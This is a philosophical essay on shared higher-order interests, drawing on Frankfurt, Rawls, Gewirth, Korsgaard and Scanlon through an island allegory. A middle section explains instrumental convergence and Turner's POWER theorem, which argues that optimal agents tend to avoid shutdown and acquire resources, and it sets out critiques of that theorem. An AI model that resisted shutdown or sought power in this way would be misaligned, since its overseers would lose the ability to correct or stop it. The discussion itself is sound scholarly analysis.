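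The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. When he takes the drug he acts freely, since he is doing what he wants for a reason he endorses. But he lacks free will, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, because he only happens to want to act on his desire for the drug and would have taken it in any case.

In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described the ability that makes higher-order interests possible. People can step back and observe what is going on in their minds. They may approve or disapprove of what they find, and may want to stay as they are or to change.

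Second-order desires differ widely between people and can be as particular as any other desires. Bo wants to be moved by his wish to obey the head of his order, even on mornings when he would rather go fishing. A monk in a rival order may want just as strongly to obey someone else, and an anarchist may want to stop wanting to obey anybody. Second-order desires can also be about trivial things. Lecture notes from MIT mention Jeanette Kennett's example of wanting to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful.

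Second-order desires aren't always a better guide than first-order ones to what someone should do. The MIT notes describe a hypnotist who implants a second-order desire in you. If you then bring your other desires into line with it, Frankfurt's account seems to imply that you have free will. Similarly, a system that gradually led Di to prefer quiet could also lead her to approve of preferring it. Anyone who then checked her second-order desires would find nothing wrong. Upbringing can have a milder effect of the same kind. A woman whose parents taught her that music is sinful may wish she didn't want to play the drums, and still be freer if she plays them.

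It is also unclear why we should stop at the second order, since people can have desires about their second-order desires. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more weight on which of these attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. This may tell us which desires are most truly someone's own. But people are often most wholehearted about a particular faith, craft or person, so wholeheartedness doesn't help us find what they share.

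### Interests that most goals depend on

Feinberg's welfare interests are higher-order in the sense that they are more general. They are interests in what a person needs to pursue further goals, whatever those goals are. His examples include health and having enough money. Cy, who climbs, and Bo, who sings, both need their lungs. A system could therefore know that Di has an interest in clean water without knowing that she plays the drums.

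A person can have a welfare interest in something he doesn't want. Suppose a man is so absorbed in writing a book that he ignores an infected cut. He doesn't want treatment, but he has an interest in it, because he won't finish the book if he gets blood poisoning. Feinberg thinks that to the extent people are rational, they want, at least to some degree, anything they believe they have a stake in. So if the man understood what the infection could do, we would expect him to want treatment.

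A welfare interest can still concern one particular person. Feinberg describes someone who needs another person's help to advance any of his own interests. The helper's good is then one of his welfare interests, just as his own health is. A baby on the island would have such an interest in the good of whoever looks after it. If the islanders came to depend on Ada's system for all their food, they would have a similar interest in keeping it running, even if they hated it.

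Mill's "permanent interests of man as a progressive being" are similar but more demanding. Like a welfare interest, a permanent interest presumably lasts through changes in what a person wants. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill called security the most vital of all interests because nobody can do without it. But a progressive being is one that can improve, and Mill thought that people develop their judgment by making choices. On a natural reading, then, Di has a permanent interest in liberty both because it helps her get what she already wants and because using it will make her a better judge of how to live. If a system kept the islanders healthy and comfortable but made every decision for them, it would serve many of their welfare interests while failing them as progressive beings.

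### The interests that Rawls puts first

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted to find principles of justice for a democratic society whose members disagree about religion and how to live. He assumed that its citizens have two "moral powers". One is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what is worth wanting and doing in life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them.

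The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three higher-order interests that Rawls bases on this picture. The first two are people's interests in developing and exercising each of the two powers, and the third is their interest in advancing whatever conception of the good they actually hold.

Rawls changed his terms over time. *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), also known as the Dewey Lectures, emphasized the theory's debt to Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is where he began to describe people as having a "highest-order interest" in the two moral powers. The label didn't cover the interest in advancing one's actual conception of the good. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he changed "highest-order" to "higher-order" to avoid suggesting that exercising these powers was everyone's ultimate aim. The change makes the theory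 easier for Bo to accept, because he can still believe that the purpose of his life is to serve God while agreeing that the law should protect his ability to change his mind.

These interests have authority in Rawls's theory because he uses them, rather than people's particular desires, to work out what justice requires. The resulting principles limit which desires people may act on. Rawls objects to starting from existing desires because an unjust society may have produced them. In a segregated society, for example, many people may have racist preferences, and a law that gave these preferences the same weight as everyone else's would be unfair.

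Rawls gives people a self-interested reason to develop a sense of justice. He reasons that others can't trust someone who has none and will avoid her, so she will miss the benefits of cooperation. This reason is much weaker for someone like Ada, whose system could provide for her whether or not anyone trusted her. Following Hume, Rawls counts people's vulnerability to the united force of others among the conditions that make justice necessary. Ada's power would be less of a problem for the theory if she had to agree to the rules before knowing she would have it.

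### How people can choose without knowing their aims

Rawls arranges for this by imagining people who must agree on principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, race, sex, talents, religion or values, or even the history of their society. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. They also know that resources are moderately scarce and that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about religion and morality. The situation is hypothetical, and anyone can reason as if they were in it by setting aside the excluded information.

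The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the purpose of the veil by comparing Rawls with John Locke. The people who make Locke's social contract know who they are. The rich can therefore use their stronger bargaining position, and most people, including all women, could agree to give up their equal political rights. Rawls thought this result was unjust and blamed it on the parties' knowledge of who they were.

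Critics including Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel object that people can't choose rationally if they don't know what they want out of life. The reply is that they can still choose the conditions they would need to pursue it. Suppose the four islanders have to agree on rules before finding out which of them they are. Someone proposes silence across the whole island. Each can see that this would suit her very well if she turned out to be Ada, and would take away what she most enjoys if she turned out to be Di. She can't argue for the rule by saying she loves silence, because she doesn't know whether she does.

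Someone else proposes that Bo's order should be able to force its members to keep their vows. Bo might welcome this rule today. But everyone behind the veil knows that people sometimes lose their faith, and has an interest in being able to revise their conception of the good, so they all have a reason to reject the rule.

People need certain things to serve their three higher-order interests, whatever their lives turn out to be like. They need liberties of conscience, thought and association to work out what they believe, live by it, and give it up if they change their minds. They need a range of opportunities, and access to positions of responsibility with the legal powers that go with them. They need income and wealth, which are useful for almost any aim because people can exchange them for so many things. They also need what Rawls calls the social bases of self-respect, such as equal citizenship,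 which give people confidence that their aims are worth pursuing.

Rawls calls all of these primary goods. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he first described them as things any rational person should want, whatever her plan of life. Basing them on the moral powers gives a more definite reason to include each one, but critics still deny that the list is neutral between ways of life.

The people behind the veil prefer more of these goods to less, and they aren't envious, so they care about how much they will have rather than whether others will have more. Rawls concludes that they would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and would accept economic inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the worst off. This conclusion is much less secure than the list of goods. The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would choose to maximise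 average utility, and Amartya Sen thinks several principles would be reasonable, so the choice would have no definite answer.

Rawls later described these people as trustees, each acting for someone whose aims the trustee doesn't know. A system that knew little about the islanders could reason in much the same way, but Ada's system would probably know a good deal about them, including that Di drums. Rawls hides such facts to make the choice of principles fair. He doesn't suggest that a trustee who has agreed on fair rules should then ignore the drumming when looking for a house for Di.

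### Where the verdicts on Bo, Cy and Di differ

Bo wants his vow of obedience to govern him even when he is tired of it, which is a second-order volition. Suppose he asks the system to stop him if he ever tries to leave the order. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not about what others should do for people, but a system that served second-order volitions would apparently have to agree. It would be acting like a friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at her request.

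The higher-order interests Rawls describes lead to the opposite answer. If Bo has an interest in being able to revise his conception of the good, he must be able to leave. Mill took a similar view of the more extreme case of selling oneself into slavery, arguing that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free not to be free. The vow itself is still acceptable, because Bo also has an interest in advancing the conception of the good he holds now. The system should therefore let him obey for as long as he likes and needn't keep asking whether he is sure.

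Bo could object that the system is refusing the wish he cares about most, and the refusal does harm him. But his case differs from the smoker's. She probably still wishes she didn't want cigarettes while she searches for them, whereas Bo, if he loses his faith, will probably also stop wanting to want to obey. If the system had granted his wish, it would then be keeping him in an order he wants to leave, on reflection as well as on impulse, for the sake of his earlier self.

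Bo's welfare interests have little bearing on whether he can leave, since the order may feed and house him well. They would matter if the head of the order told him to fast until he became ill. He would still have an interest in eating, even if he sincerely wanted to obey.

If Cy feels afraid at the foot of the cliff and wants his love of climbing to overcome the fear, his second-order volition favours the climb. If he climbs compulsively and wishes he could stop, he is more like the unwilling addict, and keeping the cliffs open may not benefit him. In both cases, his welfare interest in staying alive counts against a dangerous climb. But on Feinberg's account, health matters to Cy partly because it lets him pursue goals like climbing, so it would be strange to protect his health by removing the goal.

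The interests Rawls describes also conflict in Cy's case. He has an interest in living by his own conception of the good, but a fatal fall would end his ability to form or pursue any conception. The system therefore has good reason to warn him about loose rock and keep the rescue helicopter ready. It is harder to say whether the system should ever stop him.

Di may never have asked herself whether she wants to want to drum. This doesn't make her a wanton, since she may care a good deal about which desires move her in the rest of her life. But a system that protected only second-order desires would then have no reason to protect her drumming. Protecting her welfare interests wouldn't help much either, because she would have her health and enough money on the silent island with its warm houses. A system that served everyone's welfare interests and nothing else could therefore give Ada the island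 she asked for.

Feinberg would probably count Di's drumming as an ulterior interest, but an ulterior interest is an interest in a particular goal, and the other islanders don't share hers. Rawls's theory protects her drumming more directly, because everyone has an interest in advancing their own conception of the good, and drumming is part of Di's. Rules that banned her main pursuit while leaving the others free to follow theirs might also damage her self-respect. This doesn't entitle her to drum whenever she likes, because people behind the veil would know that everyone needs sleep and would surely accept some limits on noise at night.

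### Needs, harm and dislike

Ada may say that the drums harm her, and Di may say that silence harms her. If every frustrated want were a harm, both would be right. Mill's harm principle allows society to use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. Since almost anything a person does frustrates somebody, the principle would then hardly limit the use of force.

In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) try to solve this problem by basing harm on needs instead of attitudes. They call a need absolute if the person who has it can't give it up. A hunger striker can refuse food, but he can't stop needing it. A murderer needs a weapon only as long as he intends to kill someone. People can be wrong about their absolute needs, and can't discover them by introspection as they can their desires.

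Feinberg's welfare interests don't depend on wants either, but they are interests in means to further goals. McLeod and colleagues think absolute needs matter because of the moral importance of the being that has them, not because meeting them serves some further end.

They treat Rawls's moral powers as another kind of need, which they call constitutive because having these powers is part of being a person rather than a means to becoming one. A human being who loses them is no longer a person in Rawls's sense, whereas someone who is starving still is. Babies are still protected, because they have absolute needs as living creatures and need the chance to develop the powers.

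On this account, there are two ways to harm someone. One is to cause or prolong damage to her body that reduces her ability to meet her needs, or stops that ability from developing. The other is to cause or prolong conditions around her that interfere with this ability, or with the full and informed exercise of her moral powers. McLeod and colleagues give the example of a jaguar in a zoo, which may eat more regularly than it would in the wild, but which captivity typically harms because it can no longer hunt. Islanders could be harmed in the same way if their system fed and housed them but left them nothing to decide.

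Offence differs from harm because it depends on the offended person's attitude. When we take offence, we take it at something, usually because we think it is wrong or it conflicts with our idea of a good life. But we can be harmed by something we know nothing about. Taking offence also requires the moral powers, and being offended doesn't take them away. McLeod and colleagues add that offence is easier to fake convincingly than harm, which is a good reason for a system not to rely on how upset people say they are.

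So Di isn't harming Ada by playing the drums if Ada only hates the sound, but she is if the drums keep Ada awake for weeks until she can't look after herself.

It is less clear whether enforced silence would harm Di. She could still meet her bodily needs, make judgments about justice, and form a conception of the good. McLeod and colleagues describe the second moral power as the capacity to form such a conception, whereas Rawls also includes revising and pursuing it. If fully exercising this power includes pursuing what one values, a ban on drumming could harm Di. Otherwise, her loss may not count as harm any more than Ada's irritation does, even though it seems far more serious.

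Di can object to the ban without settling this, because Ada wants to use force and so has to justify it. Ada's dislike of drumming doesn't show that Di is harming her. Ada could still appeal to something else, such as her ownership of the island, since McLeod and colleagues reject the part of Mill's principle that makes preventing harm the only legitimate reason for coercion.

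## Whether all agents share the same higher-order interests

Rawls assumed that citizens of a democratic society have an interest in forming, revising and pursuing their aims, but he didn't try to prove that every agent must have it. If every agent has it, Ada's system could protect this interest for Bo, Cy, Di and any stranger who landed on the island without first finding out what each of them cares about. Some philosophers have tried to derive such interests from what it is to act. AI researchers have argued that agents with very different goals, including machines, would seek many of the same means. Psychologists have looked for shared values more directly, by surveying people in dozens of countries.

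### From acting for a purpose to claiming a right

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth made one of the most ambitious attempts to show that all agents share the same higher-order interests. He argued that anyone who acts must accept that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument, which we can apply to Cy in five steps.

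1. Cy climbs for a purpose, such as reaching the top of the cliff. He therefore regards this purpose as good.
2. He can't expect to achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so he must regard them as necessary goods.
3. He must therefore think, "I must have freedom and well-being."
4. So he must also think that other people ought not to take them away, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
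5. His reason for claiming this right is simply that he is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same reason, so he must accept that they all have the same right.

In the first step, "good" means "worth doing" and has no moral meaning. A burglar regards stealing as good in this sense.

Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Coercion, deception and addiction can all take it away. Well-being includes life, health, and the means of staying alive, such as food and shelter. It also includes safety from theft, slander and broken promises, which lets people keep the abilities they have. Education, income and self-esteem are included too, because they help people do more. The list overlaps a good deal with Feinberg's welfare interests and Rawls's primary goods.

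Some purposes don't require all of this. A woman who gives her life to save her child, for example, achieves her purpose by dying. Gewirth can reply that he means what agents generally need to succeed, and that hardly anyone has only one purpose. This reply makes the second step plausible for nearly everybody, but doesn't show that it holds for every possible agent.

It is also unclear why Cy should care about what agents in general need, rather than what he needs for climbing. In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn (2024) answers that a prudent person knows her purposes may change. She wants to be able to achieve her future purposes too, so she thinks of herself as an agent in general and claims a right to what any agent would need. She doesn't claim a right to a personal trainer just because she now hopes to climb the Matterhorn.

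Bo is a problem for this answer if he asks the system to hold him to his vow, because he would then be trying to stop a future, faithless Bo from getting what he wants. Bauhn could call this imprudent, since he takes his idea of prudence from Aristotle, for whom a prudent man considers what makes a whole life good. But caring about one's whole life requires much more than acting for a purpose. Piper makes a similar complaint about Gewirth himself in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She thinks he begins with very weak premises and adds stronger, more value-laden ones as he goes.

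### Whether needing something gives a person a right to it

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth step, from needing freedom and well-being to claiming a right to them. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) presents Gewirth's defence as a proof by contradiction. If Cy denies that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone, he accepts that they may interfere with them. He therefore accepts that it is permissible for him to lack them, which contradicts his earlier claim that he must have them.

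Bernard Williams replied in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that Cy needn't lay down any rule for other people. He can badly want to keep his freedom, and resist anyone who tries to take it, without thinking that they ought to leave him alone. That doesn't mean he gives them permission to interfere. A runner may think she must stay in front without thinking the woman behind her ought to slow down. Her "must" expresses how much winning matters to her, while "ought" and "may" concern what the rules require or allow.

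Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right is quite different from saying that one needs something. He thought people can claim rights only where social rules establish them, and that many societies have had no such rules. Claiming a right in one of these societies would be like trying to cash a cheque where there was no money. He compared belief in human rights with belief in witches and unicorns.

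This objection is weaker than Williams's. People can demand that others leave them alone, and think the demand justified, even if their language has no word for a right. But Williams would still ask why every agent must make such a demand, rather than just defend herself.

Others accept that Cy might make the demand, but deny that it leads to morality. The philosopher Adina Schwartz, reviewing Gewirth's book in 1979, argued that it may be both prudent for each agent to demand rights and rational to refuse them to everyone else. R. M. Hare argued that when I say that others *prudentially* ought to do something, I must mean that it is in their interest, not mine. Gewirth answered that Hare had misplaced the word, which describes Cy's own reasons for saying that others ought to leave him alone.

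Gewirth's answer clarifies what Cy is saying, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should listen. According to Bauhn, the critics overlook that a prudent agent already sees herself as an agent in general, so consistency requires her to grant every other agent what she claims for herself. But she can see herself this way without taking the side of all agents. A goalkeeper can want whatever any goalkeeper needs to play well without hoping that the opposing goalkeeper gets it too.

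Gewirth's argument is stronger in the fifth step, once someone has claimed a right. Suppose Ada says that she has a right to freedom because she is unusually clever. She would then have to accept that she would lose this right if she became less clever. But she would still be an agent, and would need her freedom as much as before. So if she must claim the right because of her need as an agent, she can't restrict it to clever people.

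If Williams is right, Gewirth hasn't shown that Ada contradicts herself when she ignores Di's claims. But the first two steps of Gewirth's argument still give Ada and Di each a good reason to want freedom and well-being for herself, which is already a shared interest of the general kind.

### Whether these interests come with being an agent

Christine Korsgaard, whose Kantian ethics Gibbard criticised with his example of the coherent Caligula, tries to show that we must value our capacity to set ourselves aims. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that our reasons come from what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as parent, citizen or drummer. Most of these are contingent. Bo might stop thinking of himself as a member of his order, for example. But if he gave up all his practical identities, he would have no reason to do anything,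 so he needs at least some of them. He has this need because he is a human being who can reflect on his impulses and must decide which to act on, not because he belongs to his order. Korsgaard concludes that if he values anything, he must value his own humanity, and then argues that he must also value other people's.

Philosophers call attempts like this to base norms on what it is to be an agent "constitutivism". They usually compare acting to playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces without regard to the rules, or without any interest in checkmate, isn't really playing. Similarly, on Korsgaard's later view, someone who doesn't try to unify herself as the author of what she does isn't really acting.

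Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents are supposed to have. If we tell him that his movements don't count as actions, he can reply that he is happy to be a shmagent. The rules of chess give you a reason to protect your king only if you have a reason to play chess rather than some other game. Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise have authority over us only if we have a reason to be agents.

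One reply is that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents, since even asking for a reason is something agents do. This shows at most that we are stuck with agency, and being stuck with a game doesn't give its rules authority. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norms get their authority. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no further reason to be an agent. This seems right in principle, since a father has reasons to feed his daughter whether or not he had a good reason to become one.

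But even if constitutivists can answer Enoch, they may not have found interests shared by everything we would ordinarily call an agent, because the more they require of an agent, the fewer things qualify. A machine could plan brilliantly and carry out its plans exactly without ever asking which of its aims it endorsed. Korsgaard might deny that it was fully an agent, but the people living alongside it still couldn't assume that it valued its own capacity to choose its aims, let alone their capacity to choose theirs.

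### Means that help with most goals

The argument from AI research assumes much less about agents. It concerns what would help them get whatever they want, rather than what they must value for its own sake. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

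Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most have a reason to, since a dispute with the tax office would interfere with their other goals. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach would usually have a reason to stay in existence, so that it could keep counting. Bostrom's other examples of things an agent would usually have reason to do include acquiring resources, improving its own thinking and keeping its final goals unchanged.

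The last of these is quite different from the interest that Rawls describes. An agent that wants to count sand has a reason to keep wanting to, because it will count less sand if it stops, whereas Rawls's citizens want to be able to reconsider what they live for. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. He also allows exceptions for machines, such as an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. But even this agent changes its goals to serve the ones it already has. A sand-counter and Bo may both have an interest in surviving, but the sand-counter may have nothing like Bo's interest in being able to leave his order.

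*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this idea mathematically. In a simple case, an agent chooses between two doors. Door A leads to one end state, and door B leads to three. Once the agent has gone through a door, it chooses one of the end states there and stays in it for good. Each end state has a reward, a number measuring how well it fits the agent's goals. We don't know the goals, so we draw the four rewards independently at random from the same range. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are behind door B, so door B is the right choice with probability 3/4.

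Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. They write this as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. V\*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total over all future steps into a kind of average per step, which stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

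Suppose the rewards in our example are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent behind door A has to take the one end state there, which is worth 1/2 on average. An agent behind door B can take the best of three, which is worth 3/4 on average. These averages are the POWER of the two positions.

The main theorem covers every way of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, so the rewards needn't be random. If one end state is worth 1 and the other three are worth nothing, three of the four ways to place the 1 put it behind door B. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour door B.

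The theorem applies to an agent that always acts optimally, knows which state it is in, and moves among a finite number of states. The agent must also care only about its average reward in the long run, so the states it passes through on the way don't count. It must be possible to swap some states so that the smaller set of long-run outcomes fits inside the larger one, and neither set may share states with any other outcome that could be best for the agent. Under these conditions, at least as many shufflings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A related result covers agents that care more about the near future, but it requires a closer match between the two sets of options.

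Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, like the one behind door A. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would usually avoid it. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one fixed state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. So staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

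### What the theorem leaves open

More power isn't always worth having. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which a longer route leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, and a shorter route leads to a position from which it can reach only two of them. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, the first position has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But the longer route is better only a third of the time, because in the other two thirds the agent can reach the best end state by the shorter route.

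A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts shuffled goals, but people don't build agents by shuffling goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. We wouldn't learn much about Di by imagining someone who loved accountancy as much as she loves drums. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

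The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could make Dreamland harmless by having the agent do nothing there except count sheep. If agents still chose to go there, this would be an easy way to keep them out of trouble. If they didn't, because they could see that the states in Dreamland were all much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

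Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions Bostrom's inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, a robot that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

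Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires we choose at random. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, its desires are equally likely to favour either act. The example of the doors shows how this is consistent with Turner's result. If door B led to one of its three end states by chance, the agent would be as likely to prefer door A as door B. Door B has an advantage only because the agent can choose among the end states after going through it.

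Gallow does find that random desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, give the agent more choices later, and preserve its present desires. But he finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. A new and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow on goal preservation, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. This is compatible with Gallow's finding, because an agent could tend to keep its goals even if giving them up wouldn't be irrational.

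Turner later said that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies show what trained systems will do. The paper already included the caveats that trained systems are rarely optimal and that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. None of this makes the mathematics wrong. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is sensible to guess that it would rather choose among three options than be given only one, but that guess may be wrong about a particular agent.

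### What people in different countries value

We can ask human beings what they value, since they aren't random agents. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared survey results from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Respondents rated how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives, and the researchers grouped the values into ten types.

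The rankings were surprisingly similar across nations. On average, people ranked benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), self-direction (independence in thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) highest. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism came in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power came at the bottom. In 83% of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average ranking across nations, where 1 is a perfect match. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies everywhere need people to cooperate, work willingly and stay committed to their groups, and that they encourage values that serve these needs.

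The high ranking of self-direction is some evidence that people widely share an interest in choosing their own aims. The low ranking of power is not clear evidence against instrumental convergence, because the survey used "power" to mean status and control over other people, while Turner's measure concerns the ability to achieve one's goals. Someone can care little about dominating others and still want to keep her options open.

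However, the study compares averages, and people within a country can disagree sharply even when its average matches those of other countries. Bo would presumably put tradition near the top, so a system that relied on the average ranking would give little weight to the value he has built his life around. People can also agree that a value matters but disagree about what it requires. Ada may value benevolence as highly as Di does and still think that turning the island silent is a kindness.

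### Whether primary goods suit every way of life

Critics of Rawls doubted that his primary goods serve everyone's aims equally well. Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that some people could reasonably not prefer more wealth to less. Her example was someone who finds her good in fulfilling work and thinks more than a modest amount of wealth would corrupt her.

Thomas Nagel made a broader criticism the same year in a review, *Rawls on Justice*. He argued that primary goods help with many plans of life but are less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of community. Rawls's choosers therefore seem to start from an individualistic idea of the good, on which it is best for each person to follow her own path without interference.

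Rawls pointed out that nobody has to keep money they don't want, so Bo can give his share away if his order requires poverty. In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), he added that wealth needn't serve private consumption, since churches and other associations can also own it and use it for shared purposes.

These answers don't help someone whose good life depends on how everyone else behaves. If Bo believed that prayer was worthless unless the whole island joined in, freedom of worship would give him little of what he wanted. Ada's wish for a silent island also depends on what everyone else does. Rawls accepted in his later work that no society can make room for every way of life. He thought this was regrettable but not necessarily unfair, because justice requires fairness to persons, not equal success for every conception of the good.

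Rawls's later defence of the list, which bases it on the moral powers, works best for people who already share his picture of citizens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he intended the original position to help people work out what follows from convictions about justice that they already hold. Piper objects that in the Dewey Lectures Rawls gives the choosers such a strong interest in justice that they are bound to choose his principles. Selfish or cynical people, whom the argument might have been meant to persuade, can deny that they have this interest.

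In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem, that people need different amounts of the same goods to live equally well. Suppose Cy can no longer walk. If he and Di have the same income, he has to spend much of his on a wheelchair and help with the stairs, and may still be unable to reach places Di can walk to. Sen thought that Rawls paid too much attention to goods and too little to what they do for people. He proposed comparing people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be.

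Rawls replied in *Political Liberalism* that he assumed, for the purposes of his theory, that everyone could take part in society over a complete life. If illness or an accident left someone unable to do so, legislators could provide medical care once they knew how common the problem was and what it cost to treat. He also thought an index of primary goods was more practical, because citizens can see who has which rights and how much income, whereas capabilities are harder to measure.

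As Rawls recognised, this leaves out people with severe and permanent disabilities, and for them Sen's objection remains strong. But Sen doesn't deny that Cy and Di share an interest in getting around, only that giving them equal amounts of money serves it equally well.

### Wanting the same thing

Even if everyone had the same interests, they might not be able to satisfy them together. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant recalls that Francis I of France is supposed to have pledged that he wanted whatever the emperor Charles V wanted. They both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it.

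In Kant's story of two kings, Francis and Charles had the same desire in one sense, since each wanted to rule Milan. But Francis wanted Francis to rule it, and Charles wanted Charles to rule it, so they wanted incompatible outcomes. If both had wanted Charles to rule Milan, they would have had nothing to fight about. Kant used the story to show that a principle telling each person to pursue his own happiness doesn't produce harmony, even though everyone wants to be happy.

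Many of the interests that agents may share can bring them into conflict. If every agent benefits from having more resources, and there aren't enough to go round, each has a reason to take what another needs. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, though their theorems don't prove it. Gallow points out that if power is just the ability to achieve one's own ends, there is no general reason to think one agent's gain must be another's loss. Whether it is depends on the agents' ends and what they need to achieve them.

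Other shared interests are easier to satisfy together. Bo can be safe from assault without making Cy less safe, and both can be free to change their minds about religion, but they can't both use the last seat in the rescue helicopter. So a system should check whether everyone can satisfy a shared interest at the same time before serving it because everyone has it. Ada and Di both have an interest in living by their own aims, but they can't both decide how much noise there is on the island.

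## How to weigh a personal project against an interest that everyone shares

Even when everyone can satisfy a shared interest at once, serving it uses up resources that someone wanted for another purpose. Suppose the island's supply boat has room for one more crate this month. It can carry antibiotics for Cy, who has an infected leg, or slates for the roof of Bo's chapel. Most people would send the antibiotics, however badly Bo wanted the slates. It is harder to say why, since the chapel may matter more to Bo than almost anything matters to Cy.

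### Strength of desire and strength of claim

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that this willingness makes the man's claim on others for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help getting enough to eat. He used "urgency" to mean the strength of a person's claim on others, as distinct from the strength of the person's desire.

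Scanlon thought that virtually any theory of right needs a standard for comparing what an action does for different people. He called a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. To see the problem with a subjective standard, suppose Bo has the same infection as Cy.

1. The antibiotics would help Bo and Cy equally, so they have equally strong claims to them.
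2. Bo would rather have the slates than the antibiotics.
3. If the strength of a person's claim depends on the strength of his preference, Bo has a stronger claim to the slates than to the antibiotics.
4. So Bo has a stronger claim to the slates than Cy has to the antibiotics, and the boat should bring the slates.

The first two steps describe the case, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the third step. Bo's willingness to stay ill shows how much the chapel matters to him, but it doesn't show how much Cy should give up for it.

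Bo's wish for a chapel and his wish to be healthy conflict with each other, so the conflict alone doesn't show which one he would be better off without. A defender of the subjective standard might say he should lose the wish for a chapel, but anyone who picks either wish is already ranking them by something other than their strength.

In a passage that Wisniewski quotes in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, Scanlon thought it clear that the standards we actually use in moral judgments are objective. But he thought the reasons for using them were inconclusive and possibly circular. If we ask why Cy's antibiotics are more urgent than Bo's slates, a natural answer is that health is more important than a chapel. Bo disagrees, so we ask what makes health more important. If the answer is that people can reasonably demand help with their health but not with their chapels, we have assumed the difference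 in urgency that we were trying to explain.

We could look for the standard in facts about human nature, or in what people with different aims would agree to use. Bo may object to both, because he doesn't regard the chapel as a matter of taste and may believe that everyone needs salvation more than health. The others can answer that they don't share his faith, and that a standard for settling claims between people has to be one they can all use. This is a good answer, but it justifies putting health first on grounds of fairness, not because anyone has discovered what is best for Bo.

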